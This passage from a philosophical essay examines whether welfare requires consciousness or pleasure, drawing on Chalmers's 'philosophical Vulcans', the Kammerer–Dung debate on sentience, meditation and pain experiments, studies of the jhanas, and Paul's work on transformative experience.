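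Kriegel objects that we normally start with what welfare consists in and work out from that who can have it. If welfare consists in pleasure, for example, the beings that can have it are those that can feel pleasure. Lee's view would then depend on one of the other four explanations. Lee answers that the reasoning can also go the other way, starting with a list of good things, such as knowledge, and saying that they become good for a welfare subject who has them. He also suggests, more tentatively, that something benefits a subject only if it affects whatever makes it a subject. If consciousness is what makes it one, every benefit must affect its consciousness. The mother whose son is safe at sea would then gain nothing from his safety until she heard about it.

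Bradford could grant that all this is consistent and still ask for a reason to believe it. Lee offers several reasons. One is that people stop being welfare subjects when they die, which is also when they lose the capacity for consciousness. This holds even if a person is identical to her body and so continues to exist as a corpse. But a corpse has also lost its beliefs, desires and projects, so the example does not show which loss matters. A zombie lacks only consciousness, but philosophers disagree about whether it is a welfare subject.

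His argument about plants is stronger. People say that water is good for a rose, but a liver, a beehive and a corporation can also do well or badly in this sense. Someone who thinks roses have welfare and beehives do not must explain the difference. The difference can't be that roses are organisms, because a computer that felt pain would have welfare without being an organism, and bacteria are organisms but probably have none. Consciousness provides a single, simple test. This argument works less clearly against Bradford, who can set the standard for welfare well above roses and still include a zombie, since it has something like plans, knowledge and friends.

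Lee's view also has the odd consequence that a creature can have welfare even if nothing could make its life better or worse. His example is Zero, a creature that can only ever see grey and can't want, know or enjoy anything, but has welfare on his view because it is conscious. He compares Zero to a photon, which always has an electric charge of zero but is still the kind of thing that has a charge. He thinks it is reasonable to say that Zero is better off than someone in hell and worse off than someone in paradise. Zero is so unlike any familiar creature that the example should not count for much for or against Lee's view.

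### Vulcans and the need for pleasure

Someone can accept that welfare requires consciousness and still ask whether it requires pleasure and pain. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, another chapter of the Oxford collection, David Chalmers explores this question through imagined beings he calls philosophical Vulcans, who see, think and act consciously but never feel anything pleasant or unpleasant. The Vulcans of *Star Trek* are less extreme, since they have emotions and learn to control them. No known human is a philosophical Vulcan. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who cannot feel pain and has little or no fear or sadness, comes close to having no unpleasant feelings, but she has plenty of pleasant ones.

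Chalmers asks whether Vulcans have moral status, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake. If a runaway trolley forced the choice, he would save one conscious human rather than five zombies, but five Vulcans rather than one human. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to avoid an hour's drive, and that killing one is roughly as bad as killing a human, even if nobody else would ever be affected.

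Chalmers supports this intuition by imagining someone whose greatest joys and worst pains are barely noticeable. If she matters as much as anyone else, it is strange that a Vulcan, who feels only slightly less, should not matter at all. If she matters much less, then real people with muted emotions matter less than passionate ones, a view Chalmers calls monstrous.

A defender of pleasure and pain can choose the first option and say that any capacity for feeling, however weak, gives someone full moral status, and that people with full status have equal rights. The line between a little feeling and none would then matter a great deal, but most views draw a line somewhere. Chalmers is attracted to the view that conscious thought gives a being full moral status, so he may face a similar question about a creature with only the faintest conscious thought. His argument is more effective against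 someone who measures how much a person matters by how much she can feel.

Critics also object that Vulcans could not want anything. According to some theories, desiring something partly involves being disposed to feel pleasure at getting it or at the thought of getting it. A being without desires would have no interests, and perhaps nothing we did could wrong it. Chalmers replies that people do many dull tasks without feeling pleasure, and that neuroscientists have found separate brain systems for wanting and liking. He thinks a Vulcan scientist could want to advance science because she judged it important. The neuroscience shows that wanting can occur without liking in creatures capable of both, which makes it easier to believe, but does not establish, that a creature incapable of liking could want things.

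The philosopher Declan Smithies presses the objection with the case of Radioman, who feels an urge to turn on every radio he sees, but not because he wants to hear anything. The urge does not seem to give him a good reason to turn them on, and Smithies thinks a Vulcan's goals give her no better reason to act. Chalmers answers that the Vulcan scientist, unlike Radioman, believes her goal is worthwhile. Smithies asks what could justify that belief if nothing ever feels good or bad to her. Chalmers replies that beliefs about value might rest on basic intuitions, as beliefs about mathematics perhaps do. A hedonist like Sinhababu, who thinks feeling pleasure is our only reliable evidence about value, would reject this answer. But a pluralist already accepts such intuitions when she says knowledge is good in itself.

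Chalmers has more trouble explaining why a zombie would not matter too. He allows that a zombie might have the same kind of unfeeling goals, but has the intuition that they give moral status only to a conscious being, which raises Bradford's problem again. Chalmers suggests that things can be meaningful only to a conscious being, so friendship or knowledge can have value for someone only if they are conscious, though he calls this speculative. He is also less confident about zombies than about Vulcans. If he had to kill either one conscious chicken or a whole planet of zombies, he would kill the chicken, partly because he might be wrong about the zombies.

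The case of Vulcans is also about moral status rather than welfare. It might be wrong to kill a Vulcan because she has plans that we should respect, even if her life contained nothing good for her. Kriegel offers a case that bears more directly on welfare. He thinks that if God were about to turn you into a zombie and then offered to make you a Vulcan instead, you would be greatly relieved, because you would at least still be there. He admits that he may be failing to imagine how little anything would matter to him as a Vulcan. The relief is some evidence that experience without feeling can be good for someone, but the person who feels relieved is not yet a Vulcan and still has feelings.

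Chalmers thinks these questions could matter in practice for artificial intelligence. Engineers have standard ways of building something like perception and thought into machines, but no agreed way of building in anything like pleasure or pain. Machines might therefore become conscious before they could suffer. Anyone who thinks moral status requires pleasure or pain could then treat these machines as tools, which Chalmers thinks might be a moral catastrophe.

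### Whether consciousness is good in itself

Kriegel's preference for a mildly unpleasant life over a zombie's life suggests that experience itself has some value. Thomas Nagel thought this value was enough to make a life worth living even when the bad elements outweigh the good ones.

Charles Siewert defends a similar view by asking you to imagine a choice. You can go on living a conscious life, or you can lose consciousness permanently and keep every other benefit you thought consciousness gave you. Without consciousness, your body would still go to work, succeed and make others happy. Siewert concludes that if you would rather stay conscious, you value consciousness for its own sake. Joshua Shepherd, in *Consciousness and Moral Status*, expects that a fairly strong majority of people would choose consciousness.

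Siewert claims only that we value having some experiences for themselves. Lee objects that this is too weak to show that consciousness is intrinsically good. By the same standard, existence would be intrinsically good, because some ways of existing, such as being happy, are good. His symmetry argument develops the point:

1. Some experiences, such as delight, are good in themselves, and others, such as agony, are bad in themselves.
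2. The good ones are no more typical of consciousness than the bad ones.
3. If the good ones showed that consciousness itself is good, the bad ones would show in the same way that it is bad.
4. So the existence of good experiences does not show that consciousness itself is good.

Lee imagines a philosopher in hell, where every life is endless pain and despair. She might conclude that consciousness is bad in itself and envy philosophical zombies, which have none. We would think she was generalising from the experiences she happened to know, and Lee suspects that people who call consciousness good are doing the same. Knowledge is different, since it is hard to think of any knowledge that is bad in itself.

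The argument removes one reason for thinking consciousness good, but it does not prove that consciousness is neutral, and someone who finds Nagel's claim obvious can keep it. Lee therefore suggests a way for that person to find out how much value they think consciousness has. They compare a creature that feels nothing but pain with an unconscious one, and adjust the pain until the two seem equally good. If they stop at an intense migraine, they think consciousness is as good as such a migraine is bad.

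Lee doubts that feeling only pain could ever be better than feeling nothing. Few people would say that a patient is better off awake during a root canal. A defender of Nagel could reply that consciousness has only a tiny value, which any pain outweighs, but then it hardly matters whether consciousness has value. Or she could say that richer consciousness has more value, so a person's consciousness could outweigh pains that a fly's could not. Lee thinks this version is the most attractive, but it requires measuring how much consciousness a creature has, and people don't agree on how to do that or whether it makes sense.

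His test also suggests another explanation of Kriegel's preference. A person whose life is slightly unpleasant still remembers her childhood, talks to her friends and has interesting thoughts. Lee allows that experiences like these may be good even for someone in permanent pain. If they are, Kriegel could be right to keep his life even if consciousness is not good in itself. A hedonist could not give this reason, because he has already counted any pleasure these experiences bring in judging the life slightly unpleasant.

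### The value of complex experiences

Shepherd thinks Siewert's choice leaves out what makes consciousness worth keeping. He describes looking out of his office window and thinking about what he would lose by dying. He sees sunlight on the back of a chapel and a bare tree with red berries, hears people in the street below, and turns to find a colleague looking up from her laptop. He does not want to lose "all of this". His account of value includes affect and valence, but also the complex overall shape of an experience, which would be lost if this one were broken up into a patch of red, a sound and a quantity of pleasure.

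Shepherd also doubts that we can always measure such value. Different valuable things may call for different responses, such as producing more of some and not damaging others. One of his cases is Hedda, a mother of three left minimally conscious after a skiing accident. She sometimes makes sounds when her family is in the room, and a nurse believes she enjoys Johnny Cash. Her husband thinks she would want to die, while the nurse thinks her life could still be good with good care. Knowing how much pleasure she gets from the music would help, but they still would not know what hearing it is like for her as a whole, or how they should respond to whatever value that experience has.

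The idea of shape fits the way people describe experiences they treasure. Pluralists can also use it to explain why Vulcans' experiences might be valuable, since they might have a rich shape without any pleasure. But hedonists can accept that an experience is complex and argue that its complexity is valuable only because we enjoy it. The window scene can't settle this disagreement because Shepherd plainly enjoyed the experience.

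### Whether consciousness matters if materialism is true

These philosophers all assume that we know our experiences well enough to judge their value. François Kammerer questions this in *Ethics without sentience*. He assumes materialism, the view that the mind consists only of ordinary physical processes. But when we look inward, pain seems to be a simple quality that we know directly, not a physical process. If materialism is true, either consciousness in this sense does not exist, or it exists but is very different from how it seems. Kammerer argues that in either case consciousness probably has no special importance. It cannot matter if it does not exist, and he gives two further arguments for the case where it exists but is not what it seems.

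One of Kammerer's arguments is about creatures unlike us. Suppose scientists discover that human consciousness consists in the brain making information available to many of its systems at once, and that a rabbit's brain does something similar but not identical. Even if we knew everything about both brains, there might be no fact about whether the rabbit's version is similar enough to count as consciousness, and we would have to decide how to use the word. Kammerer thinks that whether the rabbit matters cannot depend on such a decision.

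His other argument is that if looking inward misleads us about what our own pains are, we have less reason to trust it when it seems to show us that pain is bad. Most people find the badness of pain more obvious than almost any other moral belief, because they only have to attend to a pain to know that it is bad. Kammerer suggests that an animal's pain may still be bad because the animal wants it to stop, and he thinks scientists can study what animals want without first settling what consciousness is.

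Leonard Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, replies to both arguments. Against the first, he argues that a materialist need not rely on introspection to say what "consciousness" refers to. Ordinary beliefs about what conscious creatures can do might narrow down its meaning, much as people once identified water as the clear liquid in rivers and later discovered that it was H2O. Some borderline cases would remain, but ethics already has such cases. Perhaps you are obliged to give $10 a month to charity but not $1 million, yet there is no exact cent at which the duty ends. Any other physical basis for moral status, such as having preferences, would have borderline cases too.

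On the second argument, Dung says that introspection may wrongly suggest that pain is not physical, but that it is reliable about whether we are in pain. He argues that the judgement that pain is bad is also reliable, because it does not depend on any theory of what pain is. Someone with a sore foot can think "whatever this is, it's bad" and be right even if the pain turns out to be a process in her brain.

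In *Sentientism still under threat*, Kammerer (2024) replies that Dung defends only the modest claim that consciousness sometimes matters, while Kammerer denies the stronger claim that conscious states matter in a special way that similar unconscious states do not. He also doubts that ordinary beliefs could narrow down the meaning of "consciousness" far enough. For example, many people think that someone would stay conscious if her neurons were replaced one by one with silicon parts that did the same job, which suggests that consciousness depends on what the parts do. But many also think that a nation of people passing messages as neurons do would not be conscious, which suggests that it depends on what the parts are made of.

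Thinking of consciousness as a single thing that is either present or absent does not help settle what the word "consciousness" refers to. Kammerer imagines meeting identical twins on different days and taking them for one man called Bob. He would be sure that Bob is a single person, but his certainty would not settle which twin the name refers to.

Kammerer is right that a concept can seem definite when it refers to nothing definite, but this argument does not support a conclusion as strong as his. There may be no fact about when a child becomes an adult, yet the difference between a toddler and a forty-year-old matters a great deal. Similarly, consciousness could be very important in people and in other clear cases even if there were no fact about whether rabbits are conscious. The argument does make it unreasonable to expect consciousness to divide all creatures into those that matter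 and those that do not.

He replies to the point about introspection that we thought the badness of pain was beyond doubt because we seemed to know pain directly. If that impression is mistaken, our confidence should fall. Someone who thinks the Bible contains some history can accept an error in it, but someone who thinks every word is infallible cannot. This is a good reason to give up certainty that pain is bad, but a weaker reason to doubt that it is bad at all, since Dung's thought about the sore foot only requires introspection to be ordinarily reliable.

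Kammerer can grant this and return to the claim that consciousness matters in a special way. Suppose that a patient under anaesthetic feels nothing during surgery, but her brain still registers the damage. Most people think that this hardly matters compared with feeling the knife. On a theory based on desires, the damage might matter even though she felt nothing, but only if something in her still wanted it to stop. Someone who finds that hard to accept has a reason to keep consciousness at the centre of ethics, but Kammerer would say that the reason comes from the same introspective confidence he has called into question.

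## Whether meditative states fit on a scale of pleasure and pain

Agony clearly belongs at the bottom of a scale of pleasure and pain. It is harder to place the experience of a meditator who feels a burn vividly and is at peace with it, or of one who has given up rapture for a calm she prefers. A hedonist can count such calm as a very great pleasure, but many contemplatives say it is better than pleasure and different in kind, as early Buddhists did when they ranked the fourth jhana above the more blissful third.

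If the hedonist is right, meditators should rate the states they prefer as the most pleasant. If the contemplatives are right, some meditators who have experienced both rapture and calm should rate rapture as more pleasant but still prefer calm, even when they are not tired of rapture and expect no later benefit from calm. A tranquilist would expect the preference to depend on how free of craving each state is, so two states equally free of craving should seem equally good even if one is more pleasant.

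These tests work only if "pleasant" means something other than "preferred". On Sidgwick's broad definition of pleasure, a calm that seems more desirable than rapture is a greater pleasure, so no rating could count against his view. Ratings could challenge Rawlette's view, because she thinks all pleasures share a felt quality, and meditators could report that the calm they prefer has less of it.

### Experiments on pain

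Pain researchers often ask people to rate both a pain's intensity, meaning how strong the sensation is, and its unpleasantness. The two can differ, just as a loud radio may or may not be unpleasant.

Perlman and colleagues (2010), in *Differential effects on pain intensity and unpleasantness of two meditation practices*, applied painful heat to long-term meditators and novices. In one practice, participants concentrated on a cross, away from the heat. In the other, called open monitoring, they observed whatever they felt without judging or reacting to it. During open monitoring, the pain became less unpleasant for the long-term meditators than for the novices, but not significantly less intense. Concentrating on the cross had no significant effect.

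Zorn found a similar pattern in 2021, according to *Mind-body practices, interoception and pain*, a review. Buddhist practitioners rated pain as less unpleasant than novices did, but about as intense. In both groups, people found pain less unpleasant if they were good at stepping back from their thoughts and feelings.

In other experiments, the intensity of pain also falls. *Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief*, another review, describes a 2018 experiment in which May and colleagues gave electric shocks to 32 experienced meditators. Each took part once after an injection of saline and once after naloxone, a drug that blocks the brain's opioid receptors.

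| Injection | Intensity, before and during meditation | Unpleasantness, before and during meditation |
|---|---|---|
| Saline | 6.86 and 6.41 | 4.96 and 3.98 |
| Naloxone | 6.73 and 5.53 | 4.87 and 2.95 |

Meditation reduced pain intensity by about 7% and unpleasantness by about 20% after saline, compared with about 18% and 39% after naloxone, which blocks opioids. The brain's own opioids help to relieve pain and also play a part in enjoying food and other pleasures. If meditation worked by masking pain with pleasure produced by opioids, naloxone should have weakened the effect, but the effect was stronger. This counts against one simple way of explaining equanimity as pleasure, though some pleasures may not depend on opioids.

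Comparisons between experts and novices have a further weakness, because people who mind pain less may be more likely to keep meditating. *Mindfulness meditation and placebo modulate distinct multivariate neural signatures to reduce pain* (2024) reports a trial that avoided this problem by randomly assigning 115 healthy people to four sessions of mindfulness meditation, a placebo cream, sham meditation or listening to a book. Mindfulness reduced both the intensity and the unpleasantness of pain from 49°C heat more than any of the alternatives did. This is good evidence that brief training helps, but a hedonist can say that these beginners were simply in less pain.

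Nicolardi, Simione and colleagues (2022), in *The Two Arrows of Pain*, came closer to the Buddhist question by asking about aversion. They compared 12 Theravāda monks and nuns, who averaged about 26,000 hours of practice, with 12 people who had 50 to 250 hours. Each person received 120 brief shocks to the hand while resting or meditating. After every shock, participants rated the pain, their drive to avoid it, and how far they felt caught up in it as "my pain", each from 0 to 100.

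In the less experienced group, aversion was about 9 to 13 points lower during meditation than at rest. The monastics' aversion barely changed. It was also not significantly lower than the other group's, which is some evidence against the explanation that long training had already changed how they responded to pain, so that meditating made no further difference. But the comparison is hard to interpret, because the experimenters adjusted the shocks until each person found them moderately painful. The monastics had higher pain thresholds, so they probably received stronger shocks.

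Kolev, Malinowski and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Effects of Meditation States on Neural Pain Processing*, analysed brain recordings of 34 people from the same project. Meditating left the brain's early sensory response to the shocks unchanged but altered later activity linked to attention and evaluation. This fits the idea that meditators still register pain but respond to it differently. The data overlap with those of Nicolardi and colleagues, so the result is not independent support for that idea.

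Brief laboratory pain may also be a poor guide to chronic pain. *Can You Feel the Burn?*, an editorial on mindfulness and pain, cites a meta-analysis that found only a small benefit for patients with chronic pain. Another found no good-quality evidence that mindfulness reduces the severity of acute pain or the distress it causes.

### Scoring a bad back

Suppose Nora has constant back pain and learns to experience it with complete equanimity. The table below gives invented scores from 0 to 10 for sensation, unpleasantness and craving, and its last two columns show how good or bad the moment is according to each theory.

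| Nora's state | Sensation | Unpleasantness | Craving for it to stop | Hedonism | Tranquilism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7 | 6 | 6 | −6 | −6 |
| Equanimous, and the pain no longer feels bad | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equanimous, but the pain still feels bad | 7 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The hedonist needs to know how unpleasant the pain is and how pleasant everything else in the moment is. If Nora's calm is a pleasure worth 4 points, the hedonist's score in the last row rises from −3 to +1. The tranquilist's score stays at 0 because it depends only on craving.

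Buddhists would disagree about the last row. Nora's pain is no longer bad on Baker's interpretation, but it is still suffering on the traditional classification, which counts both unpleasantness and craving. The sensation score is not needed to judge how Nora is doing on any of these views, but researchers need it to check that her back has not simply got better.

The theories disagree only about the last row, and these experiments could not have detected the combination it describes. Perlman and May measured intensity and unpleasantness but not craving. Nicolardi and colleagues measured aversion but asked for a single pain rating that covered intensity and unpleasantness. An experimenter could ask for separate ratings of intensity, unpleasantness and craving, but people might not be able to tell them apart. If Nora decides how unpleasant her pain is by noticing how much she wants it to stop,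 she will never report the combination in the last row, even if it exists.

Nora may also hardly notice her back when she is absorbed in pruning. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value*, a research agenda, lists as open questions whether felt intensity is a single dimension, and whether turning attention away from an experience changes its value other than by making it less intense. If attention matters in its own right, two equally unpleasant backaches could differ in how bad they are, and the table would need another column for attention.

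### Patients who do not seem to mind pain

Gloor cites pain asymbolia, a condition that follows brain damage, to show that pain can occur without anything being wrong with the experience. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel first described the condition in 1928. When they hurt one patient's hand, the patient laughed, said that it hurt, and held the hand out further.

In 1988, Berthier and colleagues studied six patients with damage in or near the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain. They tested three of them with an electric current. On average, these patients first called the current painful at 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. This difference was not statistically significant, but the gap between the first painful current and the first intolerable one was more than 600% greater in the patients.

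Griffith and Kind (2023), in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*, doubt that patients with pain asymbolia feel pain at all. Two patients in a 1948 study insisted that a pinprick did not hurt, even when it drew blood. One of Schilder and Stengel's patients said that a prick to her hand hurt, but that she did not know what the feeling was, and she touched her chest. Many patients had trouble understanding or producing speech, so their answers are hard to rely on.

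Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, reply that some patients have no language problems and do describe pain. They expect a person whose pain has changed greatly to be unsure what to call it. They also point to more common cases, such as reports from patients on morphine. They admit that these cases are messy too, but together the cases make it likely that pain and distress can occur separately.

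Philosophers disagree about what the patients are missing. Nikola Grahek thought their pain had lost its painfulness, which would put them in the second row of Nora's table. Klein argues in *What pain asymbolia really shows* that they have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. On that view, their pain might still feel bad even though they don't care about it, as in the third row. The hedonist and the tranquilist would then disagree about how well off they are.

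Pain asymbolia is a poor model of equanimity. Berthier's patients did not respond properly even when doctors threatened their eyes with needles, but a meditator who accepts the pain of a hot stove can still take her hand away because she knows it will burn her.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that the brain processes the motivation to seek a reward separately from the pleasure of having it. He calls these "wanting" and "liking". When he and his colleagues removed nearly all the dopamine from rats' brains, the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips when they tasted sugar, as human babies do. In other experiments, electrical stimulation made rats eat eagerly without any sign that they liked the food more.

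These results make bliss without craving, which both the hedonist and Gloor already accept, more plausible. They also count against some minimalists' suspicion that all pleasure is relief from wanting, because the rats seemed to enjoy sugar they had no drive to get. But the rats' lip-licking is only indirect evidence of conscious pleasure.

Berridge's "wanting" also differs from craving in Gloor's sense. Gloor's craving is always conscious, but "wanting" can draw an animal towards a reward without the animal being aware of the wanting. So even if a scan showed little activity in a meditator's dopamine system, she might still be craving something. The rat experiments also don't help us decide whether liking without wanting is better than a calm that contains neither.

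### Studies of the jhanas

The early jhanas sound very pleasant. In *The Spiral of Attention, Arousal, and Release*, which compares the jhanas with speaking in tongues, a meditator named David calls the experience blissful and euphoric and says, "of course, you don't want to get out of it". Another, Sarah, compares herself to a tablet dissolving in water. She also says her joy can become "a little bit of a rattle" and tends to get out of bounds.

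Sarah's remark resembles Sāriputta's claim that rapture comes to feel like an affliction. A hedonist can accept her description but argue that, once the joy has become too agitated to be entirely pleasant, a calmer state may be more pleasant overall. A meditator who moves on to it would then still be choosing the greater pleasure.

*Towards an active inference account of deep meditative deconstruction*, a 2026 theoretical paper, suggests that craving falls from each jhana to the next while valence becomes more positive. If so, a hedonist and a tranquilist would rank the jhanas in the same order, and the traditional description of the fourth jhana as neither pleasant nor painful would be misleading. To test this, researchers would have to ask meditators to rate every jhana for both craving and pleasantness.

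Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025) reported the first brain-imaging study of the jhanas in a group, in *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*. They scanned 20 meditators, who had about 17 years of experience on average, as they moved through eight jhanas. For comparison, the same people recalled the past week or counted down from 10,000 in fives. The meditators rated mostly different qualities for different states, on a scale from 1 to 10. They rated bliss or joy for the first two jhanas, contentment for the third, equanimity for the fourth and formlessness for the rest. We can't tell from an 8 for bliss and a 9 for equanimity which state was more pleasant, because the ratings measure different qualities.

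During the jhanas, activity fell in frontal regions of the brain and rose in regions towards the back. Compared with maps from many earlier studies, the activity looked least like the maps for "emotion", "mood", "valence" and "fear", and the resemblance was weaker still in the later jhanas. A contemplative might conclude that the deeper states do not fit on a scale of pleasure and pain.

Resemblance to a map is a poor guide to what a state is like for the person in it. In another study, researchers at the same laboratory used this method on a state in which meditators reported no experience at all, and the closest matches included "visual perception" and "attention".

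Earlier studies of the jhanas, such as *Dynamic brain states underlying advanced concentrative absorption meditation*, often involved only one meditator, so their results may not hold for other meditators. In one earlier case study, large-scale patterns of brain activity became stronger during the jhanas, but in the group of 20 they were mostly weaker than in the control tasks.

Researchers can measure peace separately from other good feelings. *From the attenuation of self-boundaries to inner peace*, a 2026 study of 17 people, did this for a self-induced trance rather than meditation. Scores for inner peace rose from 44.3 in an ordinary moment to 74.7 in the trance. Contentment rose from 56.6 to 73.7, but this increase was not quite statistically significant. The two scores were almost equal in the trance, so the participants did not report great peace without contentment. A similar study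 of the fourth jhana would be more useful to both sides than another brain scan.

### Cessation

The Buddha placed cessation, a state from which meditators report no experience, above all the jhanas. *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation* (Yang, Kadambi and colleagues, 2026) studied three men who said they could enter cessation at will and leave it after a time they had chosen. Each had three scanning sessions of about 15 minutes, and pressed a button as he began to enter cessation and again when he came out. Brain activity rose in some sensory regions and fell in some regions linked to memory and evaluation, but did not shut down overall.

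The men said that thinking, feeling and bodily sensation stopped. Afterwards they described vivid clarity and a strong, lasting peace. The questionnaire asked how they typically experienced cessation, and two of them answered it only after data collection had ended, so their answers are weak evidence about what they experienced in the scanner. Someone who had an experience but didn't remember it would also report that thinking, feeling and sensation had stopped.

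If the reports are accurate, people feel nothing during cessation, so it has no place on the scale of pleasure and pain. A hedonist can value it for the peace that follows, but not for itself. *Brain criticality and advanced meditation "cessation" events* is an intensive study of such events that recorded one meditator's brain waves, but more recordings of brain activity cannot show that an absence of feeling is good.

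### The Qualia Research Institute's proposals

Writers at the Qualia Research Institute argue that a single line from pain to pleasure leaves out too much, because most moments are mixed, as when a runner is elated at the finish while her blisters burn. Michael Johnson, a co-founder of the institute, proposed a triangle whose corners are positive, negative and neutral valence. An experience's position depends on how much of each it contains. The triangle places the runner's moment far from a dull wait for a bus, although both might come out at zero on a single line.

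People can agree on where an experience falls on a scale of pleasure and pain and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. For example, an experience that is 40% pleasant, 20% unpleasant and 40% neutral is acceptable if pleasure only has to outweigh pain, but not if any pain makes an experience unacceptable or if at least half of it must be pleasant.

The institute also thinks it matters which feelings occur together. Suppose two people have a headache, a stomach ache and two pleasant sensations between them. If one person has both pains, she may be miserable, but if each has one pain and one pleasure, perhaps neither suffers much, though the list of sensations is the same. This is a reason not to add up sensations one by one. But the pleasures may make the pains hurt less, in which case the sensations are not the same after all, and a hedonist can go on adding them.

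The triangle does not settle the main dispute. The institute treats equanimity as highly pleasant, while the Buddhist description of the fourth jhana would put equanimity in the neutral corner. Even if researchers agreed that it belonged there, a contemplative could still consider it the best state to be in.

Another proposal is that the most intense pleasures and pains are many times stronger than ordinary ones. If each extra point on a ten-point scale doubled the intensity, for example, a 10 would be 32 times as intense as a 5. The institute puts the jhanas among the extreme pleasures and cluster headaches among the extreme pains. If it is right, a hedonist who averages ordinary ratings will badly underestimate both.

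The institute has supported this by asking people how many times more intense their strongest experience was than their second strongest. The large numbers they gave are some evidence of a wide range but, as with Brentano's joke about the symphony and the cigar, it is doubtful that people can measure their feelings this precisely.

Johnson's symmetry theory of valence is more speculative. It assumes that each experience has a corresponding mathematical structure, and that the more symmetrical this structure is, the more pleasant the experience. Musical notes, similarly, tend to sound pleasant together when their vibrations fit. If the theory were true and researchers knew how to find the structure, they could compare how pleasant a jhana and eating a piece of chocolate are without asking people to rate them.

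Nobody knows how to work out that structure from a brain, so the theory is still a conjecture. Its supporters hope to find harmony among large-scale patterns of brain activity. Yang and colleagues found that related patterns weakened from the first jhana to the fifth and then recovered. But they measured the strength of the patterns, not their harmony, and had no pleasantness ratings for comparison, so their results neither support nor refute the theory.

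### When meditation goes badly

Studies of experts mostly include people who found meditation worth continuing. In *The Varieties of Contemplative Experience*, Lindahl, Fisher, Cooper and colleagues (2017) instead interviewed 60 Western Buddhist meditators who had had challenging experiences, along with 32 experts. Many of the meditators described fear or panic, and some had lost their sense of self or felt little emotion. The researchers chose meditators who had had difficulties, so the interviews do not show how common such problems are.

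Britton, Lindahl, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Measuring Meditation-Related Adverse Effects in Mindfulness-Based Programs*, offer a better guide to how often meditation has bad effects. They interviewed 96 people who had taken an eight-week mindfulness course. 58% reported at least one unpleasant effect, and 37% reported an effect that made it harder for them to function. Many of these effects were brief, but between 6% and 14% of participants had lasting bad effects, depending on how the researchers counted them.

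Losing the sense of self is peaceful for some people and terrifying for others, so the loss cannot be what makes the peaceful state good. A hedonist can explain the difference by saying that one experience is pleasant and the other unpleasant. A tranquilist can say that only the terrified person needs the experience to stop. Someone who values experience without a sense of self because it is accurate has to say that the terrified meditator has gained something too, though the terror may outweigh the gain.

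Emotional numbness after meditation raises the same problem for tranquilism as the dull emptiness of depression. A father might come home from a long retreat, feel almost nothing when his daughter runs to meet him, and not mind. A hedonist can say the lost joy makes the moment worse, but a tranquilist can't, because the father isn't bothered by its absence.

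## What third-person analysis may miss, and how far first-person reports can be trusted

Theo, the father who comes home from a long retreat unmoved by his daughter, may have an answer to those who pity him. He tells his wife, Mira, that he found a calm better than any joy, and that she can't judge it because she has never felt it.

Theo could mean that nobody can understand what is good about the calm without having felt it. If he is right, no description will help Mira. He could mean that she understands it well enough from his description but can't weigh it against the joy of seeing their daughter. In that case, she could rely on people who know both states. Or he could mean only that she, like most people who write about ethics, knows too few states of mind to generalise about what is good. Someone could then try to experience more of them.

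### Understanding what one has not felt

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), the philosopher L. A. Paul makes the best case that people cannot know the value of some experiences without having them. She borrows Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour and the brain. When Mary leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that Mary could not have known beforehand whether red would delight or frighten her, so she could not have known how good seeing it would be.

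Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates epistemic transformation with durian, a fruit that people either love or despise. You can't tell which you will do from hearing that it smells like dead rats. For most people, having a first child is transformative in both ways.

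This is a problem for decision theory, under which people should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the act with the highest total. A woman who decides about children by imagining motherhood has no value to put into the sum. Paul concludes that her choice is not rational if she bases it on what she thinks motherhood would be like, whether or not she decides to have children. Likewise, imagining Theo's calm as dull would not give Mira a good reason to dismiss it. Nobody has felt anything like hedonium either, so people who long for it and people who find it dreary are both guessing what it would be like.

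The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects the replies to Paul. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Zimmerman and Ullman argue that someone who has eaten green and red grapes can expect an unfamiliar yellow one to taste roughly similar. Amy Kind thinks that people with good imaginations can start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood. Paul answers Harman that if a person's earlier experience was close enough, becoming a parent was not transformative for that person. This answer preserves Paul's definition but makes it harder to know in advance which experiences are transformative.

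Yuri Cath, in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, argues that knowing what an experience is like comes in degrees. Mira may lack Theo's full knowledge of his calm and still know enough to estimate its value, perhaps from lying in the garden after a long illness. This reply is weakest for states that resemble nothing in ordinary life. A person blind from birth has nothing comparable to the yellow grape to start from when she imagines sight, and someone who has never meditated may be in a similar position with the jhana of infinite consciousness.

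Even then, she may be able to judge its value. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. This seems right about cluster headaches. Most people have never had one, but sufferers describe them as among the worst pains there are, and that is reason enough to avoid them.

People who have had headaches agree about them, but Sarah Moss sees a further difficulty when witnesses disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with childbirth. Suppose that half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who is unsure whether she will have an epidural cannot conclude that her own chance is 50%. Similarly, Mira might read that meditators rate pure awareness as deeply peaceful and still not know whether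 she is like them. So Theo is probably right that she doesn't know how the calm feels, but she can learn something about how good it is if she can find witnesses who are like her in the relevant ways.

### Judges who know both sides

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, apart from any feeling of moral obligation, that one is more desirable. If they would not give it up for any quantity of the other, it is also higher in quality. When they disagree, the majority decides. Mill thought there was no better method even for simple comparisons, such as which of two pains is sharper.

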